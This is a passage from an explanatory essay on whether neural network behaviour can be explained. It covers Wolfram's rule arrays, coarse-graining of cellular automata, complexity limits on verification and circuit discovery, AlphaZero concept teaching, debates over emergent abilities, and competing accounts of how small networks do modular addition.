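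The counting is correct, but it covers all possible strings, and trained networks are an unusual selection from them. A compression program can't shorten most strings, but it can shorten almost any English text because English is full of repetition. Training also leaves patterns in the weights. In the clock network, for example, a short formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores. Many of the digits in a weight may not matter. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Stephen Wolfram rounded a network's weights, about 100 in all, to fixed steps, and the network still produced roughly the right curve.

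Few explanations in any science would pass Yampolskiy's test if he insisted on 100% rather than 95%. The bank could tell its applicant that 98 minor facts together counted for about −2 points. That explanation is short and gets the decision right, although it leaves out what the facts were.

A short description can also be hard to understand. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Someone with the training program, the rules of chess and the random seeds could recreate its millions of weights exactly by running the training again, as long as the computer did its additions in the same order. The program, rules and seeds therefore describe the weights in far less space than the weights take up, but nobody could learn from reading that description why AlphaZero sacrificed a bishop.

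Yampolskiy writes that some decisions will "never be explainable, even in principle", but he also writes that every decision follows completely from the model and its input, so his argument could show at most that some behaviour is beyond human grasp. To establish the stronger claim through compression, someone would have to prove that a particular network has no short description of any kind. Such proofs face a general obstacle. In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that for any fixed set of axioms, there is a length above which nobody can use those axioms to prove that a particular string has no shorter description.

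Part of the argument still holds. If Lillicrap and Kording are right that capable networks store a great many arbitrary facts, those facts resemble a random string, and no person could take in an explanation that listed them all.

### Solutions that happen to work

Wolfram reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. He trained systems so simple that he could draw a picture of everything they did, and he still couldn't tell how most of them worked.

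Like the Game of Life, Wolfram's systems are made of cells that follow rules. The cells form a single row, each is black or white, and a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule picks black or white for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, which Wolfram numbers from 0 to 255. In an ordinary cellular automaton every cell follows the same rule at every step, but in Wolfram's "rule arrays" the rule can vary by cell and by step. These choices of rule correspond to a neural network's weights.

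In one experiment the choice was between rules 4 and 146. Wolfram wanted a pattern that would grow from one black cell and die out after exactly 50 steps. He changed one choice at random, kept the change unless it made the result worse, and repeated this many times. The method worked easily, and different runs found different arrays. A few were simple, but most seemed to just happen to work. Wolfram could design a simple solution by putting rule 146 in one well-chosen place, but random changes normally don't find it.

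He got similar results with more useful tasks. Arrays that combined the logical operations "and" and "exclusive-or" learned functions of three inputs, and again the solutions looked messy. He also compared the smallest possible arrays for two such functions with arrays he built from a formula. The smallest arrays had no obvious structure, while a person could follow the others even though they were considerably larger. This is another reason not to treat the shortest description as the best explanation.

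Wolfram compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is which stones were available. He thinks training picks out calculations that happen to give the right results, and that these calculations are typically computationally irreducible. People could trace every step but couldn't explain how the whole thing works. He also thinks we can't avoid this by training only understandable systems, because those systems would be much less powerful.

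If Wolfram is right, much of what networks do is beyond human grasp. It is still explainable in principle, since he accepts that we can follow all the steps.

His evidence doesn't fully support his conclusion, though. He expects the arrays to be irreducible but doesn't prove it, and he judges mostly by how complicated the pictures look. Activations can look muddled and still follow a simple scheme, as in the pentagon. Unlike addition, the goal of dying after exactly 50 steps has no regularity for training to discover. His method also does nothing to favour simple arrays, whereas weight decay favoured a simple solution in the clock network.

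Wolfram concedes that even an irreducible system contains "pockets" of regularity, which people can use to predict some of its behaviour, much as they predict the pressure of a gas.

### Predicting an unpredictable rule

The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld had looked for such pockets about 20 years earlier, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They tried to coarse-grain all 256 rules. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single symbol, and checked whether a simpler rule could predict the symbols without using the cells.

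One of their successes was rule 146, which Wolfram later used in his arrays. Under this rule, a cell turns black in two cases:

- It and both its neighbours are black.
- It is white and exactly one of its neighbours is black.

In all other cases it turns white. The rule produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all three of its cells were black. Here is what happens to nine black cells, where # is black and the gaps separate the blocks:

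```
Start     . . .   # # #   # # #   # # #   . . .
Step 1    . . #   . # #   # # #   # # .   # . .
Step 2    . # .   . . #   # # #   # . .   . # .
Step 3    # . #   . # .   # # #   . # .   # . #
```

Three black blocks have become one. The cells around it form a complicated pattern, but none of the other blocks is completely black.

We can prove that this always happens. A black cell next to a white one turns white, whatever else is nearby. Suppose three cells in a row are black after a step. If the middle one was white before, it had exactly one black neighbour. That neighbour was next to a white cell, so it should have turned white, but it didn't. The middle cell must therefore have been black, with two black neighbours. Those neighbours also stayed black, so the cells on their far sides were black too. A run of three black cells can therefore only come from a run of five, which can only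 come from a run of seven, and so on. After three steps, a block is black only if all nine cells in it and its two neighbouring blocks were black at the start.

The blocks therefore follow rule 128, under which a cell is black after an update only if it and both its neighbours were black before it. Rule 128 is easy to predict. A run of 1,001 black blocks loses one block at each end with every update, so we can calculate that one is left after 500 updates without working out the 499 in between.

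Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. They failed with the other 16, including rule 30, and didn't know whether the cause was a lack of computing power or something deeper. They also admitted that nobody had proved rule 146 irreducible. As far as they knew, rule 110 was the only one of the 256 with such a proof, and the predictable summary they found for it is correct but tells us almost nothing. Rule 110 never produces the sequence white, black, white, black, white, so if we count a block of five cells as black only when it shows that sequence, every block is white from the first step onwards.

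They could, however, build an irreducible system with a more interesting summary. Each cell holds a letter, which follows rule 110, and a digit, which follows rule 128. There is no shortcut to predicting the system's full state, but anyone can predict the digits by ignoring the letters. The example is artificial, since the letters and digits do not affect each other, but it proves that an irreducible system can have a useful summary.

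If a system is irreducible, we can't skip steps and still get every detail, but we may be able to leave out details and still answer the question we care about. For rule 146, that depends on the question. We can use the shrinking runs to predict how long a large black region will last, but not to find out whether one of Wolfram's arrays dies after exactly 50 steps. Similarly, researchers who find a predictable quantity in a network still have to check that it is relevant to what the network does.

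### What no program can decide

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually finish or run forever. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to every property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack.

For example, nobody can build a checker that correctly tells, for every program, whether it will ever print "cat". If we had one, we could use it to find out whether any other program finishes. We would remove all of that program's printing, add a last line that prints "cat", and give the result to the checker, which would return yes exactly when the original program finishes. But Turing proved that no program can always determine correctly whether another program finishes.

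It's tempting to conclude that nobody can decide whether a chatbot will ever print a particular insult. But Rice's theorem is about a single method that must work for every program, including programs that may run forever. A network with fixed weights does a fixed number of multiplications for each token and then stops. It also has only finitely many possible inputs, because a computer stores each pixel or token with a limited number of digits, and a prompt has a maximum length. We can settle any question about which token the network gives for which prompt by trying every prompt. (The theorem becomes relevant again if a language model can write notes and read them back without limit, since it might then never finish. Each token would still be a finite calculation.)

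Yampolskiy makes a related argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that some true statements of arithmetic can't be proved from a given set of axioms. He treats decisions as mathematical statements and explanations as their proofs, so some decisions would have no explanation. However, when a particular network prints "cat" for a particular picture, the network's arithmetic always serves as a proof that it does. The unprovable statements are about infinitely many numbers. Yampolskiy also notes that translating decisions into statements need not preserve their meaning, so it is hard to see why a decision would lack an explanation just because the corresponding statement lacks a proof.

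A finite check can still take far too long. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of ten tokens. A computer that tried a billion billion prompts every second would need about 3 × 10²⁴ years, which is more than 200 trillion times the age of the universe.

Engineers can do much better than trying every input. A checker can treat all inputs that put the same units above their cut-offs as one group, because a ReLU network computes the same weighted sum for all of them. But a network with 300 hidden units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ such combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking such networks is NP-complete. No known method solves every large case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, though they haven't proved it.

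Yet the same researchers wrote a program that proved facts about real networks with 300 hidden units, designed to help drones avoid collisions. They proved that one of these networks always advises a sharp right turn if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. The program could rule out huge numbers of combinations without checking each one. A proof of hardness applies to the worst networks anyone could construct, and the ones people use may be easier to verify.

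### The cost of finding a circuit

A proof that a network always turns right doesn't explain what makes it do so, so researchers also want to find the parts responsible. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard this search can be in networks without attention. They use "circuit" to mean any set of a network's neurons, not features and the weights between them.

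Adolfi and colleagues mainly ask whether a network contains a circuit of at most a certain size that on its own gives the same output as the whole network. In the exclusive-or network, h₁ alone is enough for the input (1, 0), because h₂ is 0. It isn't enough for (1, 1), where it gives 2 instead of 0. Because a circuit that works for one input may fail for others, they treat working for one input and working for every input as separate problems.

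The obvious way to find a small circuit is to try every set of neurons. A network with 50 neurons has about 10¹⁵ sets, which would take 13 days to check at a billion sets per second. A network with 100 neurons would take about 40 trillion years. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a small enough circuit for one given input is NP-complete. In general, the problem stays hard even for networks with few layers. Assuming the usual conjectures, no fast method can even guarantee a circuit within any fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

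The version that covers every input is harder still. We can quickly check a circuit proposed for one input by running it, but to confirm that it works for every input, we would also have to show that it doesn't fail on any other.

Some more modest questions can be answered quickly. Researchers can easily find all the neurons that respond strongly to one set of pictures and weakly to another. They can also find a circuit that gives the right output and identify one neuron it can't do without. A simple way is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. For 100 neurons, this takes at most 100 runs. The circuit may still contain neurons that contribute nothing, because the search stops before testing all of them.

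This may explain some puzzling results with real networks. One popular automatic method, published by Arthur Conmy and colleagues in 2023, also removes one part at a time and leaves it out if the output hardly changes. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a method this fast is unlikely to find the smallest circuits and probably finds ones with parts they don't need. The method can also produce circuits that match the network on the test inputs but not on others.

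Like the proof about checking networks, these are worst-case results. The proofs mostly show that a fast method for finding circuits would also solve other problems already known to be hard. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have some structure that makes the search easier, but say the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that don't behave as they should. One practical option is to translate the problem for one input into a standard logic problem called satisfiability. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, but existing programs solve many practical cases of it quickly. Wolfram used the same approach to find his smallest rule arrays.

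The amount of computation a search needs has little to do with the limits of human minds. A superhuman AI would face the same number of possible circuits, and once someone had found a circuit of five neurons, a student might understand it in an afternoon. If the search takes too long, the behaviour stays unexplained, possibly forever, but that doesn't put it beyond human grasp. It could still be explained in principle, because the search would eventually end. Adolfi and colleagues say that their results should not deter attempts to interpret networks, and they suggest looking for questions that are easier to answer and still useful.

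### Ideas that people may lack

A dog can watch chess for years without learning what checkmate is, and a longer or clearer explanation would not help. The philosopher Colin McGinn suggested in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989) that people are in a similar position with consciousness. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that thing. He thinks that some property of the brain explains consciousness, and that human minds are closed to this property even though there is nothing supernatural about it.

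McGinn points out that we learn about our own consciousness through introspection and about brains through our senses. Because neither source shows us what the other does, he thinks neither could lead to an idea that connects consciousness to the brain. His argument doesn't apply to explaining why a network printed a word, because we can inspect both the weights and the word, and we don't need introspection to connect them.

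The general idea of closure could still apply to networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the hope that it mostly doesn't apply. Yampolskiy thinks it will apply to superintelligent AI. He compares such an AI's explanations to lessons in quantum physics for a very young child, and points out that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, while a machine could hold a trillion.

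The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to McGinn that monkeys can't understand even the questions about electrons, whereas people understand the questions that McGinn says they can't answer. This doesn't prove that people can find the answers, but it also makes Yampolskiy's comparison with animals and small children less convincing. People also don't have to hold everything in mind at once, because they can write things down and invent terms that stand for many details. Yampolskiy concedes that, given unlimited time, people might in theory follow explanations that they can't follow in practice.

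Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think that people need to invent new terms to understand AI. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. When DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game surprised experts. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the move came from a concept people didn't have, and they say nobody has worked out what that concept is.

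Familiar words can hide such differences. In 2017 OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron" whose activation rose and fell with how positive a text was. That name may lead us to assume that the neuron matches our own idea of sentiment and to stop looking for cases where it doesn't. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name until someone has checked that it matches.

They also taught a language model new words. For each word, they trained only the list of numbers that represents it and left the model's weights unchanged. One new word let them control the length of answers. Another stood for answers the model rated as good, and they used it to find out what kinds of answers those were.

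The title of their paper overstates its argument, which doesn't show that any concept is beyond human grasp. Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be enough to describe any concept, though perhaps at great length. Someone without the word "house" could still explain what a house is, but would find it hard to discuss courthouses and houseboats. The concepts they discuss therefore belong in the weakest grade, unexplained, and they offer a way to change that.

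### Teaching grandmasters

AlphaZero is a good place to look for concepts that people lack, because it plays chess better than any person and was trained without any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports finding many human chess concepts in its activations.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went after the rest. They wanted to find concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and then teach them to some of the best players in the world. Their method had three stages:

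1. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines that it considered worse, and looked for directions in its activations that separated the two. Each direction was a candidate concept.
2. They kept candidates that fitted AlphaZero's own games better than human games, as a sign that the concept was new to people.
3. They tested whether a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn the concept from a few example positions, and dropped the candidates that it couldn't learn.

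Four grandmasters then worked unaided on chess puzzles based on the concepts. They studied the moves that AlphaZero would have chosen, then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. According to the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), all four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones. The players were about as strong as people get, and Hewitt and colleagues note that each had won a world championship title.

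Those concepts had been missing from human play, but the grandmasters learned at least part of them from examples, so cognitive closure does not explain why they were missing. Before the experiment, someone could have cited the same moves as evidence that AlphaZero works in ways people can't follow.

Four players are very few, however. If the lesson had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would improve in 1 of every 16 experiments. Schut and colleagues taught all four players, so there was no untaught group to show how much practice alone would have helped. The grandmasters also learned only to find moves, and a player can do that by developing a feel for AlphaZero's style, without being able to explain the concept or say what happens inside the network when it chooses a move.

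The third stage limits the result further, because it removed the concepts that seemed hardest to teach. Some of those might be beyond human grasp, while others might only need a better lesson than a few example positions. Telling them apart would take another experiment.

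## Do sudden new abilities show that something is unexplained?

A voiceover on the American television programme 60 Minutes claimed that some AI systems were "teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". If a model can suddenly do something nobody predicted, people may suspect that the usual account of training leaves something out.

Researchers call such skills emergent abilities, but CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that "emergent" has two meanings in discussions of language models. In the broad sense, everything a model learns is emergent, because programmers design the training program, not the abilities. In the narrow sense, an ability is emergent only if it appears suddenly and unpredictably as models get larger or train for longer. The dispute about sudden abilities concerns the narrow sense. Neither sense is exactly the same as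 weak emergence, which depends on whether there is a shortcut to the result.

### Scores that jumped

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the definition most people now use, that an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend from smaller models. They collected dozens of examples in which scores stayed close to those from guessing, then rose steeply as models got larger.

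| Task | Model | Weights at which the score rose |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting numbers with four or five digits | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

People misjudged what larger models could do on the last task. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even with 175 billion weights. Its makers suspected that the model's design or training goal was the problem, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later succeeded without that change, apparently just because it was larger.

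The sizes in the table depend on more than the task. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a version of PaLM with 62 billion weights beat guessing, while GPT-3, with almost three times as many, did not. They suggest that better training data or differences in design may be responsible.

### How steady progress can look sudden

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

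| Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

If the rows are three models of increasing size, the second model's per-token accuracy is 0.3 higher than the first's, but it scores only 0.11 on whole answers. The third model's per-token accuracy is just 0.15 higher than the second's, yet its whole-answer score rises to 0.60. Counting wrong tokens instead would show steady progress.

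Short tests make the jump look even sharper. On 100 questions, the first model has a 91% chance of getting none right, so it would probably seem to lack the ability. It would get about ten right on a test of 10,000 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent, so they also checked the argument on real models. They gave four sizes of GPT-3 two kinds of arithmetic problem and scored the same answers in two ways. The jump appeared when they required a perfect answer and disappeared when they counted the tokens that would have to change to correct each answer. When they asked more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

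Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the jumps reported there involved one of two all-or-nothing scores. One requires a perfect answer, and the other gives a point if the option the model rates most probable in a multiple-choice question is correct. On a question with two options, a model that raises the probability of the correct one from 45% to 55% goes from no points to full marks. When they instead measured the error in the probabilities, using the Brier score, the jumps they had picked out for the language model LaMDA disappeared.

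Researchers have also created such jumps on purpose. As they enlarged a network that compresses and restores pictures, its average error fell smoothly. But when they counted only the pictures restored with an error below a strict limit, the network seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

This explains the shape of the graph well, but not how a model adds. The numbers in the table don't show why the chance of getting a token right goes up, or whether the model carries digits or runs two calculations in parallel, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

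### Jumps that survive a change of score

According to CSET, the House Science Committee wrote that rigorous statistical analysis had "debunked" the 2022 claims. Schaeffer and colleagues were more careful, saying that some of the reported abilities appeared to be mirages but that language models might still have others that were real.

Wei and colleagues had raised the scoring problem themselves. On six tasks, they found that the loss was already improving in small models whose scores had not improved. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because it didn't let anyone predict the model size at which a score would rise.

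The all-or-nothing score may also be the one that matters. A call to a phone number with one wrong digit in ten won't reach the right person. Partial credit can be misleading too. The sum of 1,234 and 5,678 is 6,912, and a model that answers 1,912 gets three of the four digits right but is off by 5,000.

Some jumps remain even when tests give partial credit. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of their twelve tests, scores improved steadily as the training loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam and two sets of mathematics problems), models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

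For the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that each model assigned to the right option. This probability too began to rise only once the loss fell below a certain level. The Brier score was less clear because it also improved above that level, but it can improve even when a model gets no better at identifying the right answer. On a question with four options, a model that always puts 100% on an option picked at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that puts 25% on each option scores 0.75, although it is no better at identifying the right answer.

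### The luck of the draw

Graphs of emergent abilities usually show one model at each size, so a sudden jump could reflect either a size threshold or luck in training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin, Saphra and colleagues trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds. The networks were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes they fell into two groups, one that coped with the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

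As the networks grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of runs succeed at one size, 45% at the next and 60% at the one after that. The chance of success rises by 15 percentage points each time, but the most common result switches from failure to success at the last step. Someone who trained only one network at each size might see a jump at either step, no jump, or a success followed by a failure.

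The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with the loss on the worst token in each answer, so the scoring method isn't the whole explanation. There was also a real threshold, because the smallest networks never succeeded. Successful networks first appeared abruptly, at three layers when the researchers varied depth. But most runs failed until the networks were larger still, so a graph with one run per size would probably put the threshold in the wrong place.

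Training many large models from scratch would cost too much, so the researchers took a version of Qwen with half a billion weights, reset its last layer to random values and retrained it 80 times. When 10% of the new training material came from MMLU, the models again split into two groups. Those in the lower group scored close to zero, well below the 25% that guessing would give, because they hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. A version with 1.5 billion weights learned the format every time. Some of the jump on MMLU may therefore come from learning the format rather than from knowing more about subjects such as history or law.

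### A threshold that people can calculate

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, studied a sudden gain in ability in a setting simple enough to suggest a cause. They trained small transformers on an artificial language with 900 nouns and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. In English, "man" and "lawyer" might belong to a class whose members can walk and be tall, and "telephone" to one whose members can ring. Each noun was linked to only 15% of the properties that suited its class, so the networks never saw most of the sensible combinations.

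The network learned the grammar within about 100 updates. At around 1,000 updates, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together. Later still, it began to match nouns with properties in combinations it had never seen. Lubana and colleagues calculated that memory alone could score at most 20% on this measure, but the network reached 30 to 35%.

They compare this last change to percolation, in which water gets through porous rock once enough gaps connect. One can draw a line between a noun and a property whenever they appear together in the training data. If the data include "tall man", "walking man" and "walking lawyer", the lines lead from "lawyer" to "walking" to "man" to "tall", so the network could infer that lawyers can be tall. While there are few lines, most words belong to small, separate clusters and there are few such routes, but once there are enough lines, a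 large cluster forms and routes connect many of the words in a class.

We can estimate when this happens. Each class has 90 nouns and 1,800 properties. After the network has seen M different pairs, chosen at random, a noun has M/90 lines on average and a property has M/1,800. Following the lines from one noun to its properties and on to other nouns therefore leads to about

(M/90) × (M/1,800) = M²/162,000

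other nouns. As with measles, the cluster keeps growing if this number is above 1. For 300 pairs it is 0.56, and for 500 pairs it is 1.54. The threshold is √162,000, or about 402 pairs, out of 162,000 possible ones. The number of pairs the network has seen rises steadily, but the size of the largest cluster does not.

The threshold grows with the square root of the number of properties, so a network with four times as many properties should take twice as long to reach it. When Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties, the point at which the network's own sentences changed shifted as predicted. For putting scrambled sentences back in order, however, the delay grew with the number of properties to the power 1.5, so four times as many properties would mean waiting eight times as long. The researchers do not explain this result.

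The successful prediction is about how the threshold moves. It doesn't give the exact update at which the change occurs or show that the network follows the lines internally. Nobody knows which lines to draw for a real language model. But the experiment shows that a sudden gain can have an ordinary cause, and that people can sometimes predict how changing the data will shift it.

### What surprise is evidence of

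An unexpected ability shows that people's expectations were wrong. They may have scored answers too harshly, asked too few questions or relied on one unrepresentative model. They may also have missed an ability the model already had. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, published in 2026, cites work by Snell and colleagues in which a little extra training brought out abilities that smaller models had but could not use. Asking a trained model to "think step by step" can make it much better at mathematics without changing its weights.

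Havlík imagines a world in which people have only ever used large models. Nobody there has seen a small model fail, so nobody would call the large models' abilities emergent, even though the models are the same as ours.

An ability can also be unpredicted and still have a good explanation afterwards, like the clock network's delayed success on its test.

People can also predict something they can't explain. Babylonian astronomers reliably predicted lunar eclipses from a cycle of about 18 years without knowing that the Earth's shadow caused them, and they still regarded eclipses as omens from the gods. Similarly, someone who knows the loss of a model like those Du and colleagues trained can predict roughly when its MMLU scores will start to rise, but nobody has explained why the threshold is a loss of 2.2 and not, say, 2.5.

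Another language model can make the forecast. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) gives an example in which a language model forecast the later loss of a training run from the early part of the run and the network's design and settings. The forecasts were off by 0.045 on average, compared with 1.24 for repeating the last known value. The model forecast loss rather than abilities, and an accurate forecast doesn't explain why the loss fell.

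The fact that an ability was unexpected is therefore poor evidence that it has a supernatural cause. Even when researchers can predict an ability, that is poor evidence that anyone understands how it works. CSET calls unexpected abilities "neither magical nor inexplicable", which is reasonable if it means that they can be explained, not that they already have been.

### Forecasts made before training

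Schaeffer and colleagues found scores that rise smoothly for tasks on which others had already reported jumps. CSET notes that choosing the right score in advance is much harder, especially for a complicated task. In a competition run by Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley, forecasters in 2021 greatly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tests a year later. Their 2022 forecasts for the following year were much better.

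*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined results from 46 tests and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, scores jumped, fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. Some of the patterns changed with the details of the experiment. On a test of common sense, for example, scores rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean trend in another, which offered a different number of answer choices.

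Badly chosen training settings can also hide a trend. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with between 4 and 34 million weights to see whether they could predict the loss of larger ones. They couldn't find a reliable law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but they found an accurate one with 256. They rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, but accept that those abilities can be hard to predict. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which tries to do without the usual fixed formulas, likewise says that predicting test scores reliably remains a challenge.

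The best way to test whether someone can predict an ability is to have them register a forecast before training and score it afterwards. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) did this in small transformers for induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, if a story has mentioned "Harry Potter", induction makes "Potter" likely after the next "Harry". The part of the network that performs induction depends on another part, which forms first and lets each token take in information from the token before it. Howe used the appearance of that first part as a warning that induction would follow.

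In 30 runs that differed only in their random seeds, induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, typically 975 steps after the alarm. A rule based on the training loss put the runs in order equally well but gave only about 50 steps' notice. Howe then fixed a rule that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm, and tested it on new runs:

- With a wider network and less repetition in the text, the forecast was right in 10 runs out of 10.
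- With a different artificial language, it was right in 9 out of 10.

Howe also trained networks that could not develop induction, because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The alarm did not go off in any of these runs. Without them, a rule that always predicted induction would have looked perfect. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, and the alarm went off in all ten runs where induction could not develop. Howe had predicted this failure. A rule that also required an early sign of induction in the network's behaviour gave no false alarms.

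The fixed delay was a coincidence of the settings. When Howe halved the step size, the delay more than doubled. A better rule was that induction appears at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. For an alarm at step 5,000, this gives 5,950, close to the 5,975 that comes from adding 975. For an alarm at step 12,000, it gives 14,280, while the old rule gives 12,975. The new rule was right in all five runs of a further blind test, but Howe does not know why the factor is 1.19. The work is a preprint by a single researcher, and it covers small models and an ability whose mechanism was already partly known.

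A similar test could settle much of the argument about large models. Before training a model, a company would publish a predicted score range for each test on a list, including some it expected the model to fail, and outsiders would check the results. If smooth scores from smaller models usually led to correct forecasts, Schaeffer and colleagues would be right that the jumps only looked unpredictable. If the forecasts kept missing on the same tests, even with well-chosen settings, the case for real thresholds would be stronger.

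It would take several training runs to tell a threshold from an unlucky random seed, and a company may be willing to pay for only one run at its largest model size. The list would also leave out any ability that nobody had thought to test for.

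## How much of a network's behaviour do present explanations cover?

A company can forecast when an ability will appear, but researchers have to look inside the model to explain how it works. They have described the clock network in detail and traced some of the steps behind about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers still disagree about small networks, though one might expect explanations of those to be nearly complete and to get patchier as networks grow.

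### Adding with a pizza

Nanda and colleagues concluded that their clock network adds two numbers by adding their angles on a circle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on a clock with 59 hours and found that some used a different procedure, which the paper calls Pizza. A Pizza network also places both numbers on a circle. It then finds the point halfway between them and, in effect, doubles that point's angle. ReLU units can do this approximately by taking absolute values, so the network does not need to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other.

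On a seven-hour clock, 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. The point halfway between them is at 205.7°. Doubling that gives 411.4°, which is 51.4° past a full turn and therefore at hour 1, the correct answer to 3 + 5 on this clock.

The two procedures differ in how strongly they favour the right answer. Clock gives it the same score for every pair, while Pizza multiplies the score by the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle. These pairs all add up to 1 on the seven-hour clock:

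| Pair | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 and 5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 and 6 | 1 | 0.22 |

Pizza fails completely for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues left one Pizza network with a single circle, it got 32.8% of answers right. With three circles, it got 91.4%.

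In that network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula for 75%. Someone who had tried only the Clock formula might have thought 75% was a decent result and attributed the remaining 25% to noise.

Zhong and colleagues also found many networks that used neither procedure. Only 34% of their one-layer networks passed their strict test for placing numbers on circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. They left detailed analysis of the others to later work.

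Even the distinction between Clock and Pizza is now in doubt. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of each. They studied all the hidden units with the same frequency together, rather than one at a time. In both networks, the inputs to these units formed the filled disc that Pizza predicts. They concluded that both use the same procedure and that Clock, though possible in theory, doesn't arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also claims that the two types share one method, which combines several rough clues about the answer. Similarly, we can identify a whole number below 15 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5.

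All these accounts include circles, a few frequencies and a final score made of waves. They differ on the steps between the circles and the score, where the original explanation was least detailed. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Nanda and colleagues never explained how the hidden units compute the products that the formula needs. A formula can therefore account for 95% of the variation in a network's scores while researchers still disagree about how the network computes them.

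### Two explanations of the same shuffles

Another small task is to combine two shuffles of five cards into one shuffle with the same effect. Networks can learn to combine any two of the 120 possible shuffles. *A Toy Model of Universality* proposed that these networks turn each shuffle into a table of numbers and multiply the tables. The proposal accounted for 95 to 99% of the variation in the scores of networks that did clock addition, but only 59% for one network that combined shuffles.

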